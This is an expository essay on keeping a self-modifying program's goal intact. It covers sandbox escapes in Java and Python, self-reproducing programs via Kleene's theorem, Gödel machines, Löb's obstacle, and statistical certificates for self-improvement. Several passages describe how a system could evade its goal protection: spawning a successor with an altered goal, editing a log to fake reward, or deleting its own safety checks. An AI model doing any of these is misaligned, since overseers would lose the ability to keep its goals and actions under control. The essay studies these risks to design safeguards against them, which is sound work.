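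These reasons concern effort and lack of use, and don't show that no language can confine hostile code. The exploits do help explain why confining it took so much work. Holzinger and colleagues count more than a dozen security mechanisms that had to work together, and say that almost none of the original developers were still in charge of them.

Over the same few years, Java made its final fields more reliable and stopped trying to confine untrusted code. It can therefore increasingly protect a goal held in a field, but it can't keep part of a program away from a particular file. If the launcher loads the goal from a file each morning, something outside Java has to stop the scheduler from editing that file.

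### Python's two attempts

Python's developers gave up on confinement much earlier. Python once included a module, rexec, that ran untrusted code with a reduced set of functions. Python 2.2 redesigned how classes work, which gave programs new ways to escape the restrictions. The developers disabled rexec in version 2.3, in 2003, because nobody had the time or interest to fix it.

Victor Stinner, one of Python's core developers, later tried again with pysandbox, which ran untrusted code inside the ordinary Python interpreter and blocked the reflective features that seemed dangerous. He abandoned it in 2013 after concluding that the design was wrong. Python had too many introspection features that code could use to escape the sandbox. The interpreter was also a very large C program, and an error almost anywhere in it could defeat the protection.

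The restrictions had also made pysandbox impractical, since it blocked some basic operations, such as deleting an entry from a dictionary. Stinner recommended putting the whole interpreter inside a sandbox instead of a sandbox inside the interpreter.

### Four explanations

The Java and Python cases suggest several reasons why such restrictions fail. One is that designers make an exception for a legitimate tool. This fully explains the trouble with final fields, which programs could change using reflection as documented. It explains little about the sandbox, whose designers never meant to let applets out. In one respect, an exception is the easiest problem to fix, because designers can narrow it, as Java did with ReflectionFactory. But existing programs come to depend on it, and more than 20 years after JDK 5, Java still only warns by default when a program changes a final field through reflection.

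In other cases, trusted code acts for untrusted code. The confused deputies in the exploit study did this, but the code that overwrote final fields needed no such help. JEP 500 could make this problem more relevant to final fields because its permission depends on which module does the writing. Suppose a testing library has permission to change final fields and offers a function that does so on request. If the "goals" package is open to that library, the scheduler could have the library delete "minus" for it. The company therefore has to check what each permitted library will do for its callers. Java's developers advise libraries to ask for this permission only as a last resort, which also reduces the risk.

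A third explanation is that a lower layer doesn't follow the language's rules. Examples are JNI and Unsafe in Java and the unsafe package in Go. Stinner objected to pysandbox partly for this reason, since Python's rules hold only if the C code beneath them is correct. A language can hardly do without a lower layer, because programs have to open files and use the network, but designers can limit who may use it, and Java is moving towards that. The lower layer is a reason to restrict the scheduler's access to native code, but it doesn't show that protection within the language is useless.

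Finally, a program may be able to reach too many objects, which was Stinner's other objection. This is the problem of leaked references across a whole language. Python's designers made its objects easy to explore, so pysandbox had to find and block every dangerous route. Java's growing list of restricted packages suggests a similar problem. If a language allows everything it doesn't explicitly forbid, each new feature can create a new way around the restrictions, as Python's new classes did for rexec.

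I expect this last cause to matter most for a system meant to read all of itself, because each object it can read is another place where a reference might leak. The first two causes matter more when a program includes many third-party libraries.

### Inside or outside the process

Stinner advised putting the protection outside the process. A process is a running program with its own area of memory, which the operating system keeps separate from other programs' memory. If the launcher runs the evaluator and the goal specification in one process and the scheduler in another, reflection in the scheduler can't reach the goal. Native code in the scheduler can't overwrite the goal's memory either, unless the operating system has a flaw or gives the scheduler too much access.

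The scheduler could still read its goal by sending a request and receiving the text, much as Ungar's mirrors did with Klein. But each reading would return only a copy, and scoring each plan would require a message, which would cause a noticeable delay in a planner that compares millions of plans.

The opposing view is that Java and Python failed because their designers added confinement to languages that weren't built for it. Joe-E instead removed the dangerous features first, but it can't use most existing Java code. Hardened JavaScript, which Mark Miller helped design, is a better test because it keeps most of an ordinary language and people use it in real products.

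Hardened JavaScript first freezes the built-in objects that all JavaScript code shares, so no program can redefine them for the others. It then runs each piece of untrusted code in a compartment, which contains only the objects someone chose to put there. The `harden` function freezes an object and everything reachable through its properties, which ordinary freezing doesn't do. The launcher could harden the goal specification and its list of terms, then give the scheduler a reference to it, so that the scheduler could read every term but not change any.

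The record so far is mixed. In 2019, Figma, which makes a design tool, ran other people's plugins with a related library called the Realms shim. Security researchers found that objects from outside could leak into the confined code, and Figma switched to running plugins in a separate JavaScript engine. In 2023, the developers of hardened JavaScript fixed a flaw that let confined code reach the surrounding system's code loader because the check meant to block this missed one way of writing the request.

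The 2019 flaw arose because too many objects were reachable, and the 2023 flaw involved a facility that the surrounding system provides outside the compartment's rules. Both had specific causes that developers could address, whereas Stinner saw no way to repair pysandbox without changing its whole design. This supports the view that a language's restrictions can hold if its designers first limit what a program can reach. It doesn't show that those restrictions will withstand every attack, and some users don't rely on them alone. MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, runs add-ons in hardened JavaScript and also isolates them in a separate browser frame.

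Hardening lets the scheduler read the current goal directly and quickly, but code in the same process can still block the evaluator by never finishing. A separate process prevents that, but it protects only what the launcher puts there. If the scheduler's own process still chooses the winning score, the scheduler could pick the lowest one. To prevent this, the launcher would also have to move the comparison into the protected process and have the van take its route from there.

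## Can a program that may only read itself still produce a changed version?

All the protections so far apply to one scheduler and its goal, but they don't stop it from writing a second program with a different goal. To write one as capable as itself, the scheduler would need its own text, and a theorem Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 shows that a program can obtain its own text even in a language without reflection.

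### A program that prints itself

Sipser's MIT lecture *Recursion Theorem and Logic* starts from an apparent paradox. A car factory must contain the plans for a car and the tools to build it, so the factory seems to have to be more complicated than the car. By the same reasoning, a factory that made copies of itself would have to be more complicated than itself. A program that prints its own text runs into the same problem. It can print "Hello" by storing that word, but it can't store its whole text, because the text includes both the stored part and the code around it.

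The solution is to store part of the text and work out the rest. This is possible even in English, as in this variation on Sipser's example:

> Write out the next phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write out the next phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction ends up with a copy of it. The first half is the command, and the second half is the text it applies to. Neither half refers to the whole instruction. "Write this sentence" would be shorter, but it relies on the word "this", and a programming language may have no equivalent.

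Kleene's second recursion theorem extends the trick from printing to any other task a computer can do. Kavvos (2016), in *Kleene's Two Kinds of Recursion*, states it as follows. For any computable function f with two inputs, there is a program e such that, for every input y,

φₑ(y) ≃ f(e, y).

Here φₑ(y) is the result of running program e on y. The sign ≃ means that both sides give the same result or that neither gives one, as when a program runs forever. The function f describes a job that takes a program's text and some other input, and the theorem guarantees that some program does this job on its own text. Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, gives two simple examples:

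- If f(x, y) is just x, program e prints its own text whatever its input.
- If f(x, y) is 1 when x and y are the same and 0 otherwise, program e recognizes its own text and rejects everything else.

The proof needs a routine S that fills in one of a program's inputs in advance. If p is a program that takes two inputs, S(p, x) is the text of a program that contains x as the first input and takes only the second.

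1. Take the job "given q and y, compute f(S(q, q), y)". A computer can do this, so some program p does it.
2. Let e be S(p, p), which is p with its own text as the first input.
3. Running e on y is the same as running p on the two inputs p and y. By step 1, the result is f(S(p, p), y), which is f(e, y).

In e, the program p appears twice, once as working code and once as stored text, like the two halves of the English instruction.

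### Withholding introspection

In *Recursion Theorem*, Hadzilacos (2025) suggests thinking of the theorem as an extra instruction, GetSelf, that a programmer may use in any program. A mechanical procedure then turns that program into an ordinary one without GetSelf. Fenner (2024) says self-reference can be "baked into" a machine that does any other task.

The scheduler may therefore still be able to reconstruct its own text without a reader or a mirror. Bracha and Ungar thought the option of removing mirrors while a program runs was useful for security. Removing them would end the scheduler's access to live objects, but the scheduler could still reconstruct any text it already had the means to.

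Using a weaker language may not prevent this either. Jones carries out Kleene's construction in TINY, a language with no loops or tests, in which every program finishes in a fixed time. TINY can do little more than take apart and assemble trees, but this is enough because it represents programs as trees too.

Built-in introspection can still be much faster than Kleene's construction. Jones describes an earlier experiment in which researchers used the construction to compute factorials, such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. For the factorial of n, the language's interpreter interpreted itself at n levels, and the running time grew exponentially with n. The researchers then added a direct way to call the interpreter and a constant that always holds the text of the running program, which was easy to supply because the interpreter needs that text anyway. With these additions, the running time grew only in proportion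 to n.

Kleene's theorem also gives a program less than full reflection does. *Intensionality, Intensional Recursion, and the Gödel-Löb axiom* (2017) compares the theorem to the kind of reflection Smith had in mind. But Kavvos points out that a program in Smith's 3-LISP can access the entire state of the interpreter running it, whereas the theorem provides only the program's text. From its own text, the scheduler could determine that its planner keeps the highest score, but not which plan the planner was considering at that moment.

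Like any copy, the text can also go out of date, for instance if someone changes a rule in the scheduler but not in the stored description. If the launcher keeps the goal specification in a separate process, the scheduler's text doesn't include it.

The theorem shows that a program with a self-description exists, not that every program has one. A company that writes its own scheduler can leave the self-description out, but withholding introspection is less reliable when the company runs planners that someone else wrote.

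### A second program with another goal

A program that can read its own text can write a changed version, and it can start that version if it is allowed to run new code. Suppose the scheduler starts a copy of itself without the word "minus". The copy picks plan B, so if the van follows the copy's instructions, the customers wait longer, even though the original scheduler is unchanged and would still pick plan A.

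Besides introspection, self-modification and intercession, Bracha and Ungar list a fourth power, the ability to run code that wasn't known before the program started, which they call "a special case" of self-modification. The label makes sense if "the program" means everything that is running, because the new code becomes part of that. It fits less well if "the program" means just the scheduler, whose own structure stays the same. And if the copy runs on another computer, it's hard to say that the scheduler has modified itself in any sense.

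Forbidding the scheduler to change its own goal is different from forbidding it to bring about a system with a different goal.

| What the scheduler does | Alters its own goal? | Brings about a system with another goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes "minus" from its goal specification | Yes | Yes |
| Makes its own search faster | No | No |
| Starts an exact copy of itself | No | No |
| Starts a copy without "minus" | No | Yes |
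| Prints a copy without "minus" for a dispatcher | No | Only if somebody runs it |
| Starts a helper that finds the shortest road between two addresses | No | Yes |

Final fields, frozen objects and read-only references help enforce the first ban. The second ban is much harder to enforce and may not be what the company wants. Taken literally, it would forbid the harmless helper in the last row, whose goal is to shorten a drive rather than reduce lateness. The ban also depends on what other people do with the scheduler's output.

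Breaking the second ban doesn't require self-knowledge either. The scheduler could write a crude planner from scratch without any information about its own text. That information just makes it easier to produce a successor as capable as the original.

### Programs that write their own successors

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use Kleene's theorem to study programs that try to improve themselves. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann's observation in the late 1940s that machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things can produce offspring at least as complex. He thought machines could do the same above a critical level of complexity. His design for a self-copying machine had a constructor, a copier, a controller and a description of all three. The constructor follows the description to build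 a new machine, and the copier duplicates the description for the new machine.

Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for self-improvement, which a program crosses when it can simulate itself. Their introspection program simulates its own text for at most T steps, because a simulation without a limit might never finish. They add an evaluator, which judges the record of the simulation, and a modifier, which uses that judgement to write a new text. A scheduler built this way might simulate a morning's planning, find that it spends most of its time comparing similar routes, and write a version of itself with a faster comparison.

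They derive this program from Hartley Rogers's variant of the theorem. Under this variant, if a computable rule f turns every program text into another, some program e behaves exactly as f(e) does. Applied to the rule "simulate, judge and modify", this gives a program that behaves the same as its modified version, which is an odd result for a theory of improvement. Kleene's version fits their description better. If the job is "simulate text x, judge the result and output a modified x", it gives a program that outputs a modified version of itself. The paper's appendix describes the program this way, so the problem is in the formula rather than the idea.

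In the appendix, each program only reads itself and outputs a new text. The paper assumes, as an axiom, that this text runs at the next stage. So the self-modification Zhang and colleagues describe consists of producing a successor. A program that cannot write to itself could do this if something runs its output.

### What the formal results establish

Under the first theorem, on complete self-modification, such a program can reach any text through a finite series of successors, and no part of its working code is immune to change. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that goes through possible texts in order, so it shows only what is reachable in principle.

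The proof also assumes a free choice of modifier. Under the paper's definition of a step, a program's evaluator and modifier determine its successor, so each program follows a single path. If a scheduler's modifier copies the goal specification and all the copying code unchanged into every successor, none of its successors will lose the goal specification, regardless of what the theorem shows about other modifiers.

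Zhang and colleagues infer that the program cannot guarantee any safety rule written into its own text, because the code that enforces the rule can also be changed. I think this is right about the design in general, since nothing in it requires a modifier to keep the rule. But it doesn't show that every program of this kind can drop the rule. Zhang and colleagues also show that, with a different evaluator and modifier, their program becomes equivalent to the Gödel machine, a proposed system that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

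According to the corollary, an unconditional guarantee needs a boundary outside the program, such as a separate runtime system, hardware or an institution. The paper later calls human and institutional oversight the only such boundary at present, which seems too narrow, since operating systems already keep processes apart. Any such boundary must also cover successors, because locking the goal specification in the current program achieves little if the program can output a new version without that specification and something then runs it.

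The second theorem works in the other direction. Suppose a program can make any edit to any part of its text and still has that ability afterwards. Zhang and colleagues make two assumptions about it:

- *Self-containment*: nothing outside the program supplies it with its own text.
- *Directedness*: the program works out each edit itself from its text and its inputs. This excludes random changes and edits by someone else, but it allows rewards from outside.

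A program that can produce edited versions of itself must contain a description of itself and some means of expanding it. One possible edit is to change nothing, which makes the successor a complete copy, so the program must be able to produce its whole text. A finite text can't contain a full copy of itself as one of its parts, so the program has to build the copy from a shorter description.

A scheduler with a reader isn't self-contained and doesn't need an internal description, because the language supplies its text. The argument also requires each edit to produce a complete new text, but a Smalltalk program can replace one of its methods in place without reproducing the others.

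The third theorem applies Rice's theorem to improvement. Zhang and colleagues measure performance only by what a program computes, so no general test can tell which programs perform well enough to count as improvements. (On that measure, a planner that finds the same plans in half the time is no better than the old one.)

Hadzilacos gives a short proof of Rice's theorem that uses self-knowledge. Suppose an inspector could read any program and correctly decide whether it always scores late plans below punctual ones. Someone could then write a program that obtains its own text, runs the inspector on it, and behaves in whichever way makes the verdict wrong, so no such inspector can exist.

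Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by having their evaluator judge only the first T steps of a simulation. The evaluator always reaches a verdict, but it can miss anything that happens after step T.

### How much language models know about themselves

None of these theorems shows that an existing AI system is a program of this kind. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that their threshold is necessary. They also claim that current language models haven't crossed it, but they say this claim is an assessment of how the models are built and doesn't follow from Kleene's theorem alone.

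A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A model has far too many weights to fit into the text it can process at once, and Zhang and colleagues find no established evidence that deployed models can read or control their own weights. An agent combines a model with ordinary code that gives it tools and memory, and some agents can change that code. The Gödel Agent, for example, rewrites the code that organizes its work but not the model that the code calls, so Zhang and colleagues count its self-modification as partial.

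Experiments on whether models can introspect have had mixed results. In 2025, Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict that behaviour, which suggests that the first had some private information about itself. The same year, Song and colleagues tested 21 models and found no such advantage in the models' reports about language. Other research found that models could monitor only a small part of their internal activity. Zhang and colleagues call this mixture "quasi-introspection".

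This judgement concerns systems up to mid-2026 and could change as they do. Access to weights also depends partly on permission, since the weights are in files and whoever runs a model decides which files its tools can open. Limiting an agent to partial self-access does little to prevent successors with other goals. An agent allowed to start other agents could give one the same model and different instructions without knowing any of the weights.

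### Limiting what runs and what it can reach

Designers of capability systems can respond by restricting which code may run and what authority a new program receives.

For the first restriction, the launcher could be the only component able to start programs. The scheduler could then write any text, but the text would do nothing until the launcher ran it. The launcher could run a successor only if its goal specification, its evaluator, the code they depend on, and the planner's rule for picking a plan all exactly matched the approved versions. Only the search could change. This would rule out a copy without "minus" but allow a faster planner.

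It is hard to decide what counts as running code. Kavvos lists having a universal program, which can interpret any other program, among the conditions that a reasonable programming language meets. If the scheduler contains one, a new program can run inside the scheduler without the launcher starting anything.

Restricting authority covers that case too, because a program inside the scheduler can act only through references that the scheduler holds. In Miller's object-capability model, a separate new program also starts with only the references its creator gives it. The copy without "minus" may rank plan B higher, but it can't send the van anywhere without access to the van's instructions. Barring the scheduler from sharing that access would add little, since the scheduler could relay the copy's instructions itself.

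The scheduler's authority therefore limits what its successors can do at the start. If the scheduler can direct the van, a successor may be able to as well, and keeping the original's goal unchanged wouldn't prevent this. If a protected process chooses between the plans and sends the route to the van, the scheduler and its successors can only propose plans. A successor might never propose plan A, but it couldn't make the process choose plan B over plan A if both were proposed.

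This works for the scheduler because the company knows which power matters. The relevant powers are harder to list for a system that sends messages and writes software for people to use. Even the scheduler could print a changed copy of itself for a dispatcher, who may have the authority to install it.

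## Can self-modification be allowed if the goal is proved to survive it?

A launcher that compares texts rejects harmless rewrites of the evaluator along with harmful ones. A more permissive policy would let the scheduler rewrite any part of itself, even its goal specification, if it first proves that the rewrite serves its current goal. The best-known design of this kind is the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003).

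### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary problem solver, such as the scheduler's planner and evaluator. The other searches for proofs and can read the machine's memory, including its own code. Any part of either program may later be replaced or removed.

The machine also has a utility function, which gives a number to each situation it could be in. In Schmidhuber's main example, this number is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

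u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here s is the machine's internal state, Env is the state of its environment, r(t) is the reward at the current step t, and T is the last step. E is the average over everything that might happen. If the scheduler were a Gödel machine, its reward for each delivery could be minus the number of minutes the delivery was late.

The proof searcher works from axioms, which are statements it takes as true. They cover:

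- how each hardware instruction changes the memory
- which inputs count as rewards, and what each instruction costs
- what the designers know about the environment
- ordinary arithmetic, logic and probability
- the text of the machine's starting program
- the utility function

The starting program can contain its own description without circularity, for the same reason that a program can print itself.

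The searcher tries out small programs that build proofs line by line. Such a program can add a line only by quoting an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what some part of the memory contains. These restrictions keep invalid steps out of the proof. They also leave a small gap in the machine's introspection, because the recording instruction does not record values that change while the machine is reading them, such as the pointer to the current instruction.

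A proof-building program can also propose a rewrite, which is a piece of code that would alter the machine. The machine runs the rewrite only after proving a statement that Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

u(if the machine runs this rewrite at time t) > u(if it does not)

The rewrite can then replace almost everything, except for a few areas that the hardware reserves, such as the clock. It can even delete the proof searcher.

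The target theorem is demanding because a machine that turns down a rewrite goes on searching and might find a better one, so the right-hand side includes the value of all the rewrites it might find later. Schmidhuber derives a global optimality theorem from this. If the axioms are consistent, running an approved rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another. The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility, only prove which is higher.

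### Which goal judges a new goal?

Schmidhuber allows the machine to change its utility function, and even the target theorem, if the new versions are provably better according to the old ones. Suppose the scheduler evaluates deleting "minus". The rewritten scheduler would pick plan B, which scores worse than plan A under the current rule. Since the deletion is judged by the current rule, the scheduler would find no proof in favour of it unless its axioms were wrong.

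Rewording the rule as "zero minus total minutes late" gains nothing, so it would fail too. Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed target theorem that uses ≥ instead of >, which would allow a rewrite that provably does no harm.

But a change of goal can be worthwhile under the old goal. Suppose the delivery company offers the scheduler a second van on condition that it starts to count fuel as well as lateness. The second van might reduce lateness by more than the concern for fuel increases it. The scheduler could then prove that the switch is better under the old rule, and after that it would judge every further rewrite by the new rule. A Gödel machine can therefore change its goal, but only when the change looks worthwhile under the current goal, with all the foreseeable consequences counted.

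The guarantee also depends on the axioms. If the axioms equate lateness with the number in a log file, a proof that editing the log raises utility is valid. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which the machine gets the most reward by repeating one "pleasure center-activating" action as fast as possible. In such environments, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

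The machine has to ignore some good rewrites because it can't prove that they help. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the benefit of a rewrite can be one of them. Schmidhuber is less worried by Rice's theorem, because it concerns programs with infinitely many possible inputs, and a real machine encounters only a limited number of events in its lifetime. In practice, nobody has a precise enough model of a complex learning system, or of the world it works in, to prove much about what a change to the system would do.

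### Löb's theorem

Another difficulty arises when the rewritten program will also rewrite itself by the same method. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the generations repeat like tiles. They found that the most straightforward way to set this up is obstructed by a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, and they called this problem the Löbian obstacle.

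Let T be a set of axioms and rules of proof that includes basic arithmetic. Write □P for "T proves P". Since a proof is just a string of symbols, T can express □P and reason about it. Löb's theorem is:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The statement □P → P means "if T proves P, then P is true". Löb's theorem shows that T can prove this statement only when T can also prove P, even though the statement means only that T is reliable about P. For example, if T could prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", T would also prove that 0 = 1.

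The proof uses a statement that refers to itself. Suppose T proves □P → P, and let L be the statement "if T proves L, then P".

1. If T proves L, then T proves "if T proves L, then P", because that is what L means.
2. If T proves L, then T can also check that proof, so T proves "T proves L".
3. Putting these together, if T proves L, then T proves P. All of this reasoning can take place inside T.
4. By the starting assumption, if T proves P, then P. So T has shown that if T proves L, then P. But that statement is L, so T has proved L.
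5. T can now check its proof of L and combine it with step 4, which gives P.

### Why the scheduler can't approve its equal

Suppose the scheduler may rewrite itself only if T proves that the rewrite is safe, meaning that it won't delay any delivery. One proposed rewrite would install a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T.

1. The scheduler reads the successor's text. From this, T proves that the successor will make a rewrite b only if T proves "b is safe".
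2. The scheduler can't work out in advance every rewrite the successor will make. It needs a general argument that whatever the successor does will be safe.
3. That argument has to get from "T proves that b is safe" to "b is safe", for every b the successor might choose.
4. By Löb's theorem, T can take this step for a particular b only if T already proves that b is safe. One possible b is deleting "minus". If T could take the step for every b, it would prove that deleting "minus" is safe.

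So the scheduler has to reject the successor, even though both follow exactly the same rule. Better introspection wouldn't help, because by the end of step 1 the scheduler has already established how the successor makes decisions. The scheduler still lacks a proof that its own standard of proof is reliable.

This also casts doubt on Schmidhuber's suggestion that it may be easy to prove the benefit of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. A faster searcher helps only if the rewrites it finds are good, and proving that in general seems to require the step that Löb's theorem blocks.

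Critics have replied that people predict their own behaviour quite well without proving anything about their own logic, which is a fair argument against making proof the standard. Requiring a proof for each rewrite excludes even the most obvious successor, one that works just as the present system does. Critics miss this problem when they suggest that the requirement does little harm because it excludes only rewrites that are safe but not provably safe. Real computers face the same problem despite their limited time and memory, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for them too.

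### Ways round, and what they cost

One remedy is to give the scheduler stronger axioms than its successor. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true. A scheduler that reasons in T₁ can then approve a successor that reasons in T₀. Each successor must reason in a weaker theory than its predecessor, so a scheduler that starts ten steps above T₀ can approve only ten generations.

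Another approach is to freeze the part that approves changes. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, give the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. Each new version would have to come with a proof that it is safe until the next replacement. A text comparison would confirm that the new version either leaves the replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, unchanged or omits it entirely. The designers then have to establish only once that the checker is sound, but the system can never improve it.

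It may also help to accept good odds instead of a proof. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents would approve similar successors. The paper sketches results of that sort for agents that maximize expected utility, using versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it saw its evidence.

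### Milawa replaces its own proof checker

Milawa is a theorem prover, a program that helps people find mathematical proofs and then checks them. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes how Milawa modifies itself. Milawa starts with a simple checker that accepts only proofs with every step written out, which makes them very long. A command called "switch" replaces this checker with another that accepts shorter proofs. Milawa switches checkers repeatedly as it starts up, until it has one that can follow large steps such as rewriting a whole formula.

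Before Milawa accepts a new checker, the user must prove what Davis and Myreen call the fidelity claim. Roughly, it is:

Whenever the new checker accepts a proof, the original checker accepts some fully written-out proof of the same conclusion.

The current checker verifies the proof of the fidelity claim, but the claim always refers to the original checker, so nothing can drift over a series of replacements the way a Gödel machine's goal can. Löb's theorem is not an obstacle either, because the claim compares two checkers without asserting that what they accept is true.

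So the checker can change, but no change can add to the set of provable statements. Milawa also has a fixed command loop, and users can't redefine the functions in its 1,700-line Lisp kernel.

Proving that Milawa accepts only true statements required an argument from outside Milawa. Davis and Myreen used a different theorem prover, HOL4, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel follows this logic, and that a Lisp system they had written for the purpose runs the kernel correctly. The Lisp system has 8,200 lines of verified machine code, plus 200 lines of unverified C to start it. Together these results show that Milawa will never accept a false statement, however anyone uses "switch". The proof assumes that the processor behaves like their model of it, but it does cover the layer beneath the language, where many of the protections in Java and Python failed.

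Milawa isn't an agent and has no goal concerning the world. But a scheduler could use Milawa's method to replace its own evaluator with a faster one, after checking a proof that the two give every plan the same score. Rice's theorem wouldn't prevent this, because whoever proposes the new evaluator has to supply the proof, and the scheduler only has to check it.

### Reflection for systems that replace themselves

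Milawa's rule is too strict for a system that wants to reason in new ways, since a new checker can't accept anything that was previously unprovable. Fallenstein and Kumar wanted a rule that would allow this, and they worked in HOL4 itself. (HOL stands for higher-order logic.)

Fallenstein and Kumar used two copies of the logic. Inner HOL is a formal description of the logic, and outer HOL is the logic they use to reason about that description. A model is a way of giving the symbols a meaning, and earlier work had shown that anything inner HOL proves is true in every model of its axioms. They wrote software that builds a model in which the inner symbols mean the same as the outer ones. So if inner HOL proves a statement, the statement is true in outer HOL, which is the step the scheduler was missing.

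By Gödel's and Löb's theorems, this requires an extra assumption. Outer HOL has to assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, an infinite size so large that one can't reach it from below by combining smaller sets or by taking all the subsets of a smaller set. Inner HOL can't use that assumption in its own proofs, so the method works for only one replacement.

To go further, they implemented a technique called model polymorphism. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. The current system installs v only with a proof of this statement:

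For every t, if there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, then Safe(t, v).

To show that the current system is safe for t + 1 updates, one must show that the next version, v, is safe for the remaining t. The outer argument assumes t + 1 cardinals and the inner proof assumes t, so each update uses up one cardinal. Because the required proof covers every t at once, v can set the same requirement for its own successor. The system therefore no longer runs out of cardinals, but its designers must assume that chains of cardinals of every finite length exist, which is a weaker assumption than some that set theorists study.

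Here even the replacement mechanism may change, and only the property that each proof must establish stays fixed. Safe can stand for any property of the right form, so a mistaken definition of safety would pass from one version of the system to the next as reliably as a good one. Kumar (2017) made a related point in a set of slides, calling proofs about AI premature because the specifications are still unclear.

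Fallenstein and Kumar wrote the reflection software, about 1,800 lines of code, but left building a self-modifying system to future work. Fallenstein was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that the pair ran into difficulties the earlier theory hadn't revealed, mostly because HOL lets one definition apply to many types of object. They planned to build toy agents in HOL next.

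### GOLEM

GOLEM (Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture) keeps its goal evaluator fixed and lets the system around it change. *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) presents the architecture as a wrapper for many kinds of AI system, with a more specialized AI component that estimates probabilities. The design is meant to let a system become radically more intelligent while still pursuing its initial goals.

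This resembles the arrangement in which the launcher owns the evaluator and the scheduler may rewrite its planner. GOLEM avoids the Löbian obstacle because the system doesn't have to prove anything about its successors. But Goertzel offers only an "informal but careful argument" that GOLEM may preserve its goals, whereas Milawa has a theorem. The argument also depends on the system being unable to tamper with the evaluator, and the designers of Java's sandbox found that kind of isolation hard to achieve.

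Goertzel later took a less strict view of what should survive self-modification. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he looks for higher-level goals that would either keep a system's other goals stable or let them change at a moderate pace.

### Tests instead of proofs

Modern AI systems are too complicated for proofs of this kind, so self-improving systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine use test results to guide changes to their own code. A common rule is to accept any change that raises the score. But scores vary by chance, so a system that tries enough changes will accept some bad ones that happened to score well. Since 2025, researchers have borrowed methods from statistics to limit these mistakes.

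Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, which they revised in 2026, replace the proof with a statistical certificate. The system freezes a proposed change, then compares the changed version with the current one on fresh test cases. One version of the test works like a series of bets:

1. The evidence starts at 1.
2. For each test case, let X be the new version's score minus the old version's, a number between -1 and 1. Multiply the evidence by 1 + λX, where λ is a fixed stake between 0 and 1.
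3. Accept the change if the evidence ever reaches 1/α, where α is the risk allowed for this attempt.

If the new version is no better on average, the evidence doesn't tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To limit the risk over a lifetime, Wu and colleagues make α smaller for each attempt. If the total risk is limited to 5%, α could be 2.5% for the first attempt, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third, so the evidence would have to reach 40, then 120, then 240. The chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement stays below 5%, however many attempts follow.

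In one experiment, a program chose settings for a numerical calculation in 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. When it accepted any change that did well on eight quick tests, 76.5% of the runs included at least one change that wasn't an improvement. With the certificate, none did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but this took about nine times as many tests. A simpler rule, allowing a 5% risk for each change separately, did equally well with fewer tests. In simulations with noisier scores, the program made fewer mistakes with the certificate than with the simpler rule, but it also missed more improvements and ended with lower scores.

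They also tried it on a real image classifier. The first proposed change raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points on the confirmation images, and the system adopted it. The second raised accuracy by 0.4 points in development but lowered it by 0.02 points on the confirmation images, and the system rejected it.

### What the tests give up

A Gödel machine compares the whole future with and without a rewrite, while the certificate compares average scores on one specified evaluation. Wu and colleagues say the certificate doesn't limit the size of a rare disaster and stops applying if the system starts to meet different kinds of cases. A 5% risk of ever making a mistake also doesn't indicate how bad the mistake would be.

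The certificate doesn't establish that the goal survives, either. Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the test data and the record of the risk budget in a protected layer that no proposed change may touch. Changing the evaluator would need a separate argument. The goal stays fixed because the designers have shielded it from modification, as in GOLEM, and the statistics are used only to judge which changes to the rest of the system are worth keeping.

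A lifetime budget can also eventually stop improvement. Wu and colleagues prove that if each attempt can gather only evidence of limited strength, the system will almost certainly accept only finitely many changes, because the standard of evidence keeps rising.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) gets round this with a weaker guarantee. Its method, TRUST, limits the expected share of bad changes among those the system accepts, rather than the chance of accepting even one. Each accepted change therefore allows slightly more risk on the next. A language model also reviews each proposal and its history and recommends how much of the allowed risk to assign to it.

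TRUST was tested on AI agents that rewrote their own prompts, tools and memory to answer questions and write programs. When the agents accepted every change with a higher test score, about 46% of the accepted changes made them worse. With TRUST the figure was 2.8%, and the agents also ended with higher scores than under the other statistical methods. But the agents reused their test questions, so later changes could suit those questions by accident. TRUST corrects for this by an amount that the designers choose, and its guarantee fails if the true effect is larger than that amount.

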